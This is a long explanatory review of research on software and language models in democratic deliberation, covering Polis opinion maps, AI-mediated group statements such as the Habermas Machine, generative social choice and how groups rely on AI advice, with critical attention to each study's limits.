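In many Polis conversations, participants leave most of the vote table blank, and Polis fills the gaps with other people's average opinion. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations and found that where organisers kept letting in new statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) objects that filling the gaps this way attributes to participants views they never expressed.

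The averages also pull people who cast few votes towards the middle of the map, where they look like moderates. Polis compensates by multiplying their distance from the centre by the square root of C/P, where C is the number of statements and P is the number that the person voted on. Someone who voted on 10 of 90 statements ends up three times as far from the centre. This assumes that their other 80 votes would have continued in the same direction. Small and colleagues concede that the correction may be too strong early on, since the software tends to show people the most divisive statements first.

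Reducing the table to two dimensions hides any disagreement that doesn't line up with the main ones. If the residents split mostly over cars and opening hours, two people who disagree strongly about wheelchair access can appear side by side. Grossi adds that principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no votes, and that the clustering method can put people in a group whose centre is far from their position.

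The groups, shown as coloured areas on the screen, are less reliable than they look. Polis always chooses at least two, so a crowd without any real division still appears as two camps. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of groups, 85 had two. When Gelauff recalculated the number from the final votes, it changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. This is mainly because Polis starts each calculation from the previous one, so its groups depend partly on the order in which votes and moderators' decisions came in. Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. A different grouping would also change the consensus scores, so a resident whose statement missed the top of the list cannot check the result, whereas with a Borda count they could add up the points.

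The order of the statements matters too. Polis is more likely to show new statements, those that separate people on the map and those that attract agreement. If two statements are otherwise equal and have ten votes each, one that everyone accepted gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone rejected. A bug switched these weights off between March 2025 and July 2026, so every statement had about the same chance of appearing. Organisers who ran a conversation in those months may not know this.

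Organisers can reduce the gaps in the voting data by offering a short list of statements. When they did, the median participant voted on 93% of the statements available. Participants also cast more votes than in the open-ended conversations, a median of 33 against 27, in the same time of just under four minutes. They may have kept going because they could see the end of the list, though Gelauff stresses that the data can't establish the cause. With a short list, however, participants see few of one another's own statements. Gelauff recommends that organisers repeat the analysis after voting closes, using the complete votes and a deliberately chosen method.

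Other methods may find common ground better than Polis does. Blair and colleagues take each statement in turn, split people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and measure how well every other statement bridges that split, so they don't need a fixed set of groups. A statement's final score is its average over all the splits. In their tests, this method was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method. Gelauff also cites a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, in which people felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

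### Discussion groups cut from a map

Organisers can also use a map to decide who talks to whom. The Winterthur committee used a slider to decide how much money to allocate by algorithm, and discussed the rest in small groups. Yang and Bachmann formed these groups from the members' online votes. They worried that discussion drifts towards middle-of-the-road projects and neglects the needs of particular communities, so they wanted people with similar tastes to talk among themselves before joining the others.

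1. Principal component analysis turned each member's votes on the shortlisted projects into a position on a map.
2. The program measured the direction of each member from the average position, as an angle between 0 and 360 degrees.
3. It cut the map into six slices, like a pizza, and moved the cuts until the slices held nearly equal numbers of people.
4. The members of each slice discussed the projects and ranked five of them.
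5. Members then moved into six mixed groups, each with people from different slices, and ranked five projects again.

The clustering method in Polis could have produced one group of fifteen and another of two. Dividing the map into slices by angle avoids this, and anyone can see on a screen how the slices were made. But this method doesn't account for distance from the centre, so a member with almost average tastes ends up in the same slice as someone with extreme ones, and may have more in common with the people just across the cut.

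The points that the mixed groups gave to projects closely followed the earlier online vote (p = 0.0005). The like-minded groups' points had no statistically significant link with it (p = 0.09). This doesn't prove that the rounds differed, because a p-value of 0.09 is compatible with a real link and Yang and Bachmann don't report a direct test of the difference. But the list of winners also suggests a difference. Of the ten projects that won only because of the discussion rounds, seven got more points from the like-minded groups and three from the mixed ones.

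Sorting people into groups could produce this pattern without any discussion. A mixed group is a small sample of the whole committee, so its choices would resemble the committee's vote even if its members simply voted again without talking. Some groups came close to doing this, as more groups in the mixed round settled their differences by counting sticky notes. A like-minded group consists of people whose favourites differ from the committee's, so its vote would differ too, even without discussion. The researchers could isolate the effect of discussion by comparing each group's ranking with the one its own members' online votes would have produced.

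If people have already voted, a mixed group has little to add by voting again. It can add what the ballot couldn't record, such as whether a festival's budget is realistic or why a project matters to people with different tastes. Like-minded groups, by contrast, give a project with a few devoted supporters a chance to win. That is also a purpose of Equal Shares, so a committee that has spent half its money by that method may have less need of like-minded groups.

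In the survey afterwards, more members said that reaching a decision had been easy in the like-minded round than in the mixed one (83% against 65%), and more felt that the decisions reflected their preferences (76% against 55%). Both results are unsurprising, since people who already agree have less to settle. The greater ease doesn't necessarily mean that the decisions were better.

The order of the rounds could also have affected these answers. The like-minded groups always came first, so members entered the mixed round more tired, but with more practice and with favourites they had already defended once. Yang and Bachmann warn that the groups' mix of ages and genders may also have played a part. They compared how well the results matched individual votes for five categories of members. The match changed significantly only for the youngest third, whose votes fitted the results less well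 in the mixed groups (p = 0.047). With five comparisons, one such result could easily be chance. It would fit one member's remark, made about group work in general, that "the stronger voices sometimes had more say".

### Taking the map into the room

vTaiwan used an opinion map to choose the topics for discussion, whereas Winterthur used its map to arrange people. In December 2024, vTaiwan held an event with the Taiwan Network Information Center on how Taiwan should regulate AI, to gather views for a planned basic law. Yang and Bachmann call the method ReadTheRoom.

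By 17 December, 104 people had voted on statements in Polis, and the software had divided them into five groups, the most it allows. The organisers used the groups and the most divisive statements to draw a decision tree, a diagram that branches at the issues on which the groups disagree. ChatGPT summarised each group's views. On 20 December, 44 people came to a workshop in Taipei, where the tree showed them why they would discuss five particular statements.

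For each statement, participants first voted on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the results appeared on a screen. The moderators then invited people with different positions to give their reasons. Afterwards everyone voted again, and the moderators asked those who had changed their vote to explain why.

More than half of voters (53.1%) changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30% changed their answer on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry. The average answer on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes moved from slight opposition (−0.17) to moderate support (0.69).

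Yang and Bachmann also report a "polarisation index", which they define in two different ways. Only one definition, the spread of answers after the discussion divided by the spread before, can produce their figures. By that definition, the spread fell by a quarter for the disclosure statement and by 5% for the one about the market. As answers on disclosure converged, their average moved further against the proposal, from −0.03 to −0.34.

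It isn't clear how much of this movement came from hearing good reasons. The votes were visible as they came in, so some people may have just gone along with others. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge this and suggest some secret voting when the stakes are high. The organisers could make only the second vote secret and keep the first visible, because the moderators need it to find speakers from each side. There was also no control group that voted twice without a discussion. People often change their answers for no apparent reason, as they did when asked the same kidney-allocation questions again, and on a five-point scale even a one-point shift counts as a change.

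The participants chose to take part, and the organisers collected no demographic data, so the results can't represent the Taiwanese public. The online voters and the people in the room also overlapped only partly, so the issues that divided the first group may not have divided the second. On the same scale from −2 to 2, attendees gave an average of 1.60 to the statement that the event had helped them learn new perspectives, and 1.47 to the statement that combining votes with discussion made the outcome more convincing. But most people who give up an evening to discuss AI policy probably hope to hear other views, so a broader group might have given lower ratings.

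### Showing losers the people who disagreed with them

Most people affected by a large vote will never meet the other side in person. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map with recorded voices could partly replace such meetings, and whether it would make people more willing to accept a decision they had voted against.

The participants were 181 online workers in the United States, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. They voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, having companies strongly prefer domestic applicants to foreign ones, and using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality. Participants were randomly assigned to give an interview, see the map, do both or do neither.

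| | Saw the map | Did not see the map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave an interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| Gave no interview | 44 people | 47 people |

An AI system built on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, interviewed each person for about 45 minutes about their life, work and views on the three topics. GPT-4.1 then used the transcripts to predict how much each interviewee would support each proposal, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to identify experiences relevant to that proposal.

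A week later, everyone voted on the proposals. Those assigned to the map then saw a crowd of small figures, one per interviewee. Figures further to the right had higher predicted support, and figures higher up had more relevant experiences. A dashed line marked the crowd's average support. Interviewees could find themselves on the map and dispute the prediction. Everyone had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support. They could play recordings of these people talking about their lives, and had to guess how each would vote. On average, people opened four profiles and listened for six minutes in total.

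Finally, a page announced whether the proposal had passed. The decision always went against the participant, because Fulay and colleagues wanted to study losers.

The next table gives the map's effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The figures for interviewees combine the map's basic effect with the researchers' estimate of how an interview changed it.

| Effect of the map on | People without an interview | Interviewees |
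| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the decisions | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Feeling of understanding the decisions | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Willingness to abide by the decisions | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Respect for other participants | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Feeling of having learned about others | 1.42 | 1.07 |

Among people who had not given an interview, the effects on trust and understanding are large. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to losers' consent, is smaller and less certain (p = 0.06). It was also easy for participants to promise to abide by the decision, because no real wage or job depended on the vote.

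The map did not detectably change anyone's support for the proposals. Viewers tended to say their views had shifted, but their answers before and after the session hardly differed. The map also didn't make them more curious about the other participants or more eager to talk to them. One person feared that a conversation with someone so different would end badly for both.

Being interviewed made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who didn't see the map. But the map increased trust much less among interviewees than among people who weren't interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more in the process, so they took the defeat harder. This is a problem for the design because the map can't be made without interviews. If a town interviewed everyone and then showed everyone the map, the right-hand column would be the better guide to what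 to expect.

The trial can't show which part of the map worked. People without it saw only the result and a line saying that the majority had decided, so a plain bar chart might have helped them nearly as much. People who spent longer listening to the recordings tended to feel more connected, but listening time had little relation to most other outcomes. In follow-up interviews, several said that the voices made the others seem real. They were moved less by stories of hardship than by accounts that linked an experience to the policy, such as a nurse describing staff shortages. Some still wanted a reason for the decision itself. One objected that "because the majority of people supported this" is no reason at all, since it doesn't establish whether the policy is good for business.

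### Predictions in place of votes

A model predicted the position of each figure on the map. Fulay and colleagues checked the predictions against the interviewees' own earlier answers and found that the model put 82% of them on the correct side. That is accurate enough to give an impression of a crowd's opinions, but not to count a close vote. Suppose 100 people favour a proposal by 55 to 45 and the model gets 18 of them wrong. If it places 12 supporters among the opponents and 6 opponents among the supporters, the map shows 49 in favour and the proposal appears to fail.

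A button to dispute the prediction helps only those who look themselves up and notice the error. Where people have already voted, an organiser can place them by their votes and use the model only to find relevant passages in the interviews. Predictions are more tempting when many people have not voted, but they have the same flaw as the averages Polis uses to fill in missing votes, because both give people opinions on things nobody asked them about.

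### Trust in a staged result

The map also had to match a result that Fulay and colleagues had fixed in advance. Anyone who voted for the $30 minimum wage had to see a crowd that opposed it, and anyone who voted against it had to see a crowd in favour. The researchers did this by choosing which profiles to show. They left the predicted scores unchanged, because participants would have become suspicious if a figure marked as an opponent had praised the proposal.

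A program assigned each profile a weight that set its chance of appearing. It kept the weights as equal as possible while moving the crowd's average support towards 25 for people who had voted yes and 75 for people who had voted no. There were too few suitable profiles to reach those targets, but enough to put the average on the required side of 50. For the minimum wage, supporters saw a crowd with average support of 41, and opponents saw one with 63.

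Every recording on the map was therefore genuine, but the overall picture was false for at least one side. This was a sensible way to make every participant a loser, though it changes what the results mean. Two of the survey items that rose most clearly were "I trust the legitimacy of the votes that came of this process" and "I understood how the proposal decisions were made." Nobody could have understood that correctly, because the decision was the opposite of whatever the participant had chosen, so the map increased people's confidence in a wrong explanation.

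The sceptics were closer to the truth. One interviewee, who had not seen the map, called the process "rigged". Another, who had seen it, suspected that the percentages were not real, then came across their own recording and concluded that the profiles were genuine. The profiles were genuine, but this did not show that the sample was fair.

The trial doesn't show that trust in such maps is always misplaced, since an honest map might earn just as much trust and deserve it. But viewers saw only the profiles they were shown, and even with many sincere profiles they couldn't know whose views were missing. An organiser who wanted to push through an unpopular decision could get the same benefit by choosing whose profiles to show, without faking any. MacCoun's warning about the wish to be heard also applies to the wish to hear others.

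The remedy has to come from outside the map. Participants asked for parts of it, including vote tallies, a guarantee that a minimum number of voters would see each profile, and a trustworthy body to vouch for the process. An organiser could also publish the rule for selecting profiles and print the full crowd's average next to that of the profiles on display. In the minimum-wage vote, two participants from opposite sides would have noticed just by comparing screens that the same proposal had both passed and failed.

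A further trial could show some people a map based on a fair sample and others a map based on a filtered one, with and without these checks, and ask them which they had seen. If trust rose equally for both maps, the map would be raising trust without helping people judge the process. The checks would be worthwhile if they lowered trust in the filtered map and left trust in the fair one unchanged.

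## Language models that write a statement for the group

An opinion map can only find common ground that some participant has already put into words, whereas a language model can write something new. This helps when a group needs a joint text, such as a letter to the council or an assembly's recommendation. The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers collected the data in 2023, using language models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

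### How the Habermas Machine works

The system imitates a mediator who meets each side in private and then proposes a text. Participants never talk to one another. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model uses the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for the group.
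3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as the kidney study.
4. The program holds an election among the predicted rankings. It uses the Schulze method, under which near-identical candidates don't split the vote.
5. Steps 2 to 4 run several times, so members see more than one winner. They rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's choice.
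6. Each member privately writes a critique of that statement. The program produces revised statements in the same way, and members rank those too.
7. Members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Members have process control through their opinions and critiques. Their outcome control is weaker, since they can choose among the texts offered but can't edit them. The team removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The predicted election in step 4 did most to win people's endorsement, according to a follow-up essay by Tessler and others, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026).

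### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one random member of each group the mediator. The mediators were amateurs, but they received training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. Neither statement went through a round of critiques. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

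A further 155 people from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less illogical. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. In three other sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, members chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they did so just because they had worked on it, the researchers had another 245 people compare revisions that used their critiques with new statements that ignored them, and the revisions still did better.

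Members' views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, and found that it rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves this figure by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. Participants reported no change of view in 60% of rounds and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%.

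The paper's summary contrasts this convergence with people who "directly exchanged views, unmediated" and did not converge. Those 372 people only read and rated one another's written opinions, and couldn't ask questions or answer objections. The experiment is good evidence that a mediated statement brings opinions closer together than reading does, but it didn't test whether the statement does so more than a conversation. The convergence may not need AI, because opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

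To see how the statements treated minorities, the researchers turned each text into numbers and placed it on a line between "yes" and "no". The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because the people who disliked the first version wrote sharper critiques. The measure is rough, since members' positions on the line correlated at only 0.64 with their own ratings of the issue. Although the revised statements gave minority opinions more weight, members' own views shifted more often toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds across the three sets of groups, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

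The last test was an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and every group used the machine, so some of the change could have come from spending time on the question. The researchers checked whether slanted statements had swayed people and found no significant link.

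### What has happened since 2024

No independent team seems to have repeated these experiments. According to Oleart and Palomo Hernández's *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), DeepMind's team has used the machine only in experiments and doesn't intend to release it for public use. From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues (2025) used a related method, combining AI with online dialogue, to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because AI mediation still requires participants to read, write and come back as a discussion develops.

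*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI. They had not seen any AI-written statements, so the study measured first impressions. People who volunteer for an experiment with the Habermas Machine may be more open to AI facilitation than the residents a city would have to invite.

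### A short list that represents each group

A single statement has to suit everyone, even when people in the group hold firm, incompatible views. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a *slate*, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. With n people and k statements, each statement represents a bloc of n/k people.

Their procedure sends a language model two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* asks how highly a person would rate a statement. A *generative query* specifies a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement that would get the highest possible rating from the r-th most satisfied person in the set. If r is 1, the statement has to please only one person, and if r is the size of the set, it has to please even the least satisfied person as much as possible.

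Suppose 12 residents are to get three statements about a shopping street, one for each bloc of four people. Seven want to ban cars and five want to keep car access.

1. The generative query with r = 4 returns a statement in favour of a ban. The discriminative query finds the four people who like it most, and they leave the pool.
2. Three opponents of cars and five supporters remain. The next query returns a statement in favour of access, and four of its supporters leave.
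3. The last four people are three opponents and one supporter. The query now has to suit all of them, so it returns a compromise, perhaps a ban on Sundays.

The procedure guarantees *balanced justified representation*. This means that if at least n/k people would all rate some statement θ or higher, at least one of them gets a statement they rate θ or higher. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including those that no participant thought of. It doesn't cover groups smaller than n/k, so three wheelchair users in the example would be one person short of a claim to their own statement.

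The proof assumes that the model answers both queries perfectly, which no model does. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 people's opinions about abortion policy. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two actual ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o was poor at working out which people could agree with each other, so the researchers used a clustering program to group them and had the model write a statement for each cluster.

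Another difficulty is that thousands of opinions may not fit into one query. If opinions can differ in arbitrarily complex ways and each generative query covers at most an eighth of the people, no procedure can give the guarantee with a practical number of queries. Real opinions presumably have more structure, in which case random samples are very likely to be enough, and their size doesn't have to grow with the population.

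In the pilot, the procedure turned the 100 people's opinions into five statements. A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched each statement to 20 of them. Eighty-four thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well", the middle of the scale. The result is more convincing because these people had no part in producing the statements. But it isn't comparable with the support for a Habermas Machine statement, because having five statements gives each person more chances of a good fit.

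In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the slate's total number of words instead of its number of statements. A statement of c words needs about cn/B supporters, where n is the number of people and B is the word budget. With 50 people and a budget of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs ten supporters. This resembles the Method of Equal Shares, except that each person holds a share of the words, two in this example, instead of a sum of money. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, the sequel gives the majority's view nine-tenths of the space, because two statements of equal length would make opinion look evenly split.

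The sequel's guarantee allows for errors by the model and weakens gradually as those errors grow. On four sets of texts, drawn from drug reviews and a Polis conversation, the method scored higher than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality. The people who wrote the reviews never rated the slates, so these scores depend on estimates of the ratings they would have given.

The choice between the two designs depends on what the group has to do next. A council that reads the slate about the street learns how opinion divides, but still has to decide about the cars. The Habermas Machine is closer to what residents need if they want to send the council a single letter.

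### Does a search for agreement reward vague statements?

As with opinion maps, a popular statement can leave the disagreement unresolved. A program that writes statements and searches for the most popular one might end up with vague phrases such as "wages should be fair". Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether this happens.

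They treat a statement as ambiguous if people disagree about what it would mean in practice. Take "The city should support local culture" and the case of a grant to a commercial music festival. Raters judge whether the statement permits the grant and whether it prohibits it. If x is the average judgement, from 0 for prohibited to 1 for permitted, the disagreement is

d = 4x(1 − x)

The value d is 0 if everyone gives the same clear answer, 0.36 if nine in ten do, and 1 if they split evenly. The statement's ambiguity is the average of d over many cases.

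In four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, ambiguous statements did not attract significantly more support across the two opinion groups. When groups that had started out divided used the Habermas Machine, the more ambiguous a statement was, the fewer people strongly agreed with it. More people slightly agreed or were neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed.

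This is evidence against the simple version of the worry, but it isn't decisive. The raters were language models, and on the one topic with a human comparison, their scores correlated with people's at only 0.48. Deep divisions in a group may also produce both a vague statement and low agreement, without one causing the other. Michiel Bakker, who helped lead the Habermas Machine project, also co-wrote Dong and colleagues' paper.

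*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, by the team behind the machine, warns that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland texts. It suggests working in layers. A thousand residents, for example, would form 100 tables of ten, each with its own statement. The program would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, producing ten texts, and finally among those ten texts. People could inspect the statements at every level, but the views of a minority spread thinly across the tables could disappear at the first step. Nobody seems to have tried this approach yet.

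Designers can also measure more than a statement's popularity. *Agora* (2026), a tool for practising consensus-finding with AI characters, scores a statement's clarity and specificity separately from its support. Fish and colleagues asked people how well a statement captured their view instead of whether they agreed with it. Someone who wants a $15 minimum wage can agree that wages should be fair, but is unlikely to call that an excellent summary of their position.

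### Hidden conflict and missing conversation

Even a precise statement can leave out what the group still disagrees about. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine rests on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. Habermas thought real argument requires people to be open to agreement, but he didn't make agreement the goal, and he called consensus "unattainable". The machine cannot return the finding that the members' positions are irreconcilable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar objection from the philosopher Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reach their own views through discussion.

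Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can report several opinions, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of a disagreement. The follow-up essay gives the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The procedure allows this but doesn't require it, since a sentence about an unresolved dispute stays in only if the model predicts that members will rank the text highly. After a third of the rounds, participants felt that their original opinion still expressed their view better than the group's statement did. A reader of the final text wouldn't know how many people felt this way unless someone printed the number beneath it.

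The loss of conversation is harder to repair. Palomo Hernández points out that participants work alone, only writing opinions and judging texts, and never have to defend a reason to someone who rejects it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra imagines people in separate pods who make policy through the machine, and doubts that this counts as deliberation. He thinks people discover what others value through friction with them. He also notes that the experiments did not measure trust, empathy or respect between participants.

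The team accepts that private mediation loses non-verbal cues and the chance to form relationships. But nobody can dominate the discussion and awkward things are easier to say, two advantages that people also saw in Spliddit. In surveys after the sessions, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, hardly any felt unwanted pressure, and many said they had learned about other views. Still, knowing an opponent's opinion is different from respecting them, and the map experiment of Fulay and colleagues found that people can gain respect for others without wanting to talk to them. A third set of groups who just talked for the same 15 minutes would have shown what participants lost by using the machine.

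Conversation also lets people correct mistakes. The committee member who wanted more money for a festival did so because she had seen a quote for the stage. She could mention the quote in her written opinion, and the statement might include it, but the others couldn't ask her who had supplied it. The machine doesn't check facts or inform anyone, a gap that *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists in its sample description of the system. Tessler and colleagues therefore want it to be part of a longer process, with careful recruitment and a balanced range of participants. In such a process, members could start a discussion from the machine's draft.

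### Systems that report disagreement

Some designers treat a failure to agree as a useful result. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a three-stage system for policymakers.

1. A language model draws up a list of the people a policy would affect and gives each a demographic profile and a set of values. The user can supply these instead.
2. These simulated stakeholders debate. Each proposal must set out its claim and grounds in a standard form. An objection has to quote the argument it attacks, and counts as conceded if it gets no answer. The program records all this as a graph of arguments and derives from it whether any proposal has survived the objections.
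3. One or more reports assess the proposals by different standards, such as ethical traditions or the United Nations' development goals.

Suppose a simulated shift worker proposes night buses and a simulated taxpayer objects to the cost. If neither gives way, the minister gets both positions, the reasons for them and the point they disagree on. That is more useful than a bland text in favour of affordable transport. The rule about unanswered objections suits software, which can always reply, but in a real meeting someone may stay silent because they are shy or had to leave early.

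However, no real shift workers or taxpayers take part in the debates. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the debates carry the biases of the underlying models and should not count as consulting the population. Their system can replay past policy debates, with web searches restricted to earlier dates. They report no figures on how well it reproduces those debates and no trial with policymakers.

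*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated discussions with a real deliberative poll. It found that looking like a deliberation, matching the population's opinions and changing position in response to others' arguments are separate properties, so a realistic debate may lack the other two. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), groups of models agreed more than the people they stood in for. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that current models struggle to combine different perspectives in their reasoning. A system like KITA AI could therefore miss conflicts it is meant to report. It seems most useful before a consultation, for listing people to invite and questions to ask them.

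### What would make a summary checkable

All these systems compress many contributions into a short text, and a reader can't tell from the text what was left out. Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for such summaries in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). A summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, let readers trace its claims to the evidence, let the people it represents contest it, and connect clearly to a decision.

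The summary and the residents' comments have to be linked in both directions. If "Most residents want fewer cars" links to seven comments out of 12, anyone can read the seven and count them. This catches invented or exaggerated claims, but not omissions. To catch omissions, each resident needs a link from their own comment to the sentences that reflect it. A resident whose point about wheelchair access has no link then knows that the summary left it out.

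When there are thousands of comments, an organiser can also check the summary against a random sample. If the summary omits a concern that 10% of people raised, a sample of 50 comments has only about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it too. If only 1% raised it, that chance is about 60%, so small minorities depend on being able to look up their own comments.

To preserve dissent, a group statement needs to include what the objection was, how many people shared it and what reasons they gave. A phrase such as "some participants had concerns" is not enough. A slate does part of this, because each statement represents a known number of people. Fish and colleagues also published their participants' full responses, so outsiders can compare the five statements with the originals. They could do this because the responses came from a research survey. When residents describe an illness or a dispute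 with a neighbour, the organiser may need to remove identifying details before publishing, which makes it harder to trace a statement back to the responses.

The right to object is the standard the Habermas Machine comes closest to meeting. Members can criticise a draft, and in tests their critiques changed the text in ways they liked. But they can't see how the model predicted they would rank the statements, and an error in that prediction could eliminate the statement they would have preferred before they read it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests displaying these predictions so that people can correct them. Once the revised statement has won the last vote, a member who still rejects it has no further way to object. The organiser could let that member attach a short dissent in their own words, as judges do, which wouldn't require anyone else's approval or another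 run of the program.

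## Explained AI advice to a group that decides

A parole board or an admissions committee might use AI as an adviser that recommends a decision on each case and leaves the choice to the members, whereas the Habermas Machine writes a text and asks people to endorse it. Some of the adviser's recommendations later prove right or wrong, so researchers can count a group's mistakes as well as ask how satisfied its members were. *Over-reliance* means following a wrong recommendation, and *under-reliance* means rejecting a correct one.

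### Groups follow advice more than individuals do

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three. The participants, all online workers in the United States, read the profiles of six defendants and decided whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Each profile came with a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a model that predicts reoffending. Groups discussed each case in a chatroom until everyone agreed.

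Everyone had first practised on eight other defendants and learned what happened to them, so they knew the model was often wrong. It was right on about 57% of the cases in the main task. Nobody received an explanation of its predictions.

| | Individuals | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that matched the model's prediction | 60% | 73% |
| Under-reliance (share of correct predictions rejected) | 37% | 24% |
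| Over-reliance (share of wrong predictions followed) | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions, all defendants | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Correct decisions, Black defendants | 48% | 57% |
| Correct decisions, White defendants | 62% | 59% |

Groups followed the model more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out. At the rates in the table, if the model is right in 57 of 100 cases, individuals would follow 36 of the correct predictions and reject 20 of the wrong ones, making 56 correct decisions. Groups would follow 43 and reject 14, making 57. The small difference in accuracy that Chiang and colleagues measured was not statistically significant.

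If the model were right 80% of the time, and neither groups nor individuals changed how they treated its advice, groups would make about 67% of decisions correctly and individuals about 60%. Deferring to the model is therefore most harmful when it is weak, or weak on one kind of case, and members cannot notice this from a recommendation alone.

The chat logs may explain why groups deferred. Many discussions opened with the model's prediction, and some members used it to settle disagreements. "Let's just go with the machine," wrote one. This makes it easier to reach a decision when everyone has to agree, but it gives the model the most influence over the cases that divide people. Groups did sometimes overrule the model, and when they were right to do so, they were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that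 this happens when one member has a strong view.

It is unclear whether groups decided more fairly than individuals. The gap in accuracy between Black and White defendants was 14 percentage points for individuals and 2 for groups (p = 0.028), but partly because groups were less accurate than individuals on White defendants. Both groups and individuals predicted reoffending 8 or 9 points more often for Black defendants, although the same share of each race had actually reoffended. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on the other measures of fairness. The groups' decisions were no less fair even though they relied more on a model known for racial bias.

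The participants were anonymous strangers without expertise, and the task was hard. In a pilot without the model, people got only 47.5% of the cases right. An experienced parole board might have better reasons to overrule a recommendation, or might be more set in its habits.

### A devil's advocate against the machine

A traditional remedy for groups that agree too easily is a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own opinion. The role is unpleasant, and people often play it unconvincingly. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to GPT-3.5, a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

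The researchers trained their own model to predict reoffending, deliberately removing Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences from its training data. The model was right 66% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on such defendants. In the experiment, 350 people formed 120 groups. Each person made a prediction alone, saw the model's recommendation, discussed the case and then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the group's decision.

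Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, which challenged either the model's recommendation or the group's initial majority, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part throughout. The interactive versions handled each new message in three steps:

1. The language model classified the message as analysis of the case, a question, or neither. It replied only to analysis.
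2. It checked whether the writer agreed with the view it had to challenge.
3. If so, it posted one or two sentences questioning the writer's reasoning.

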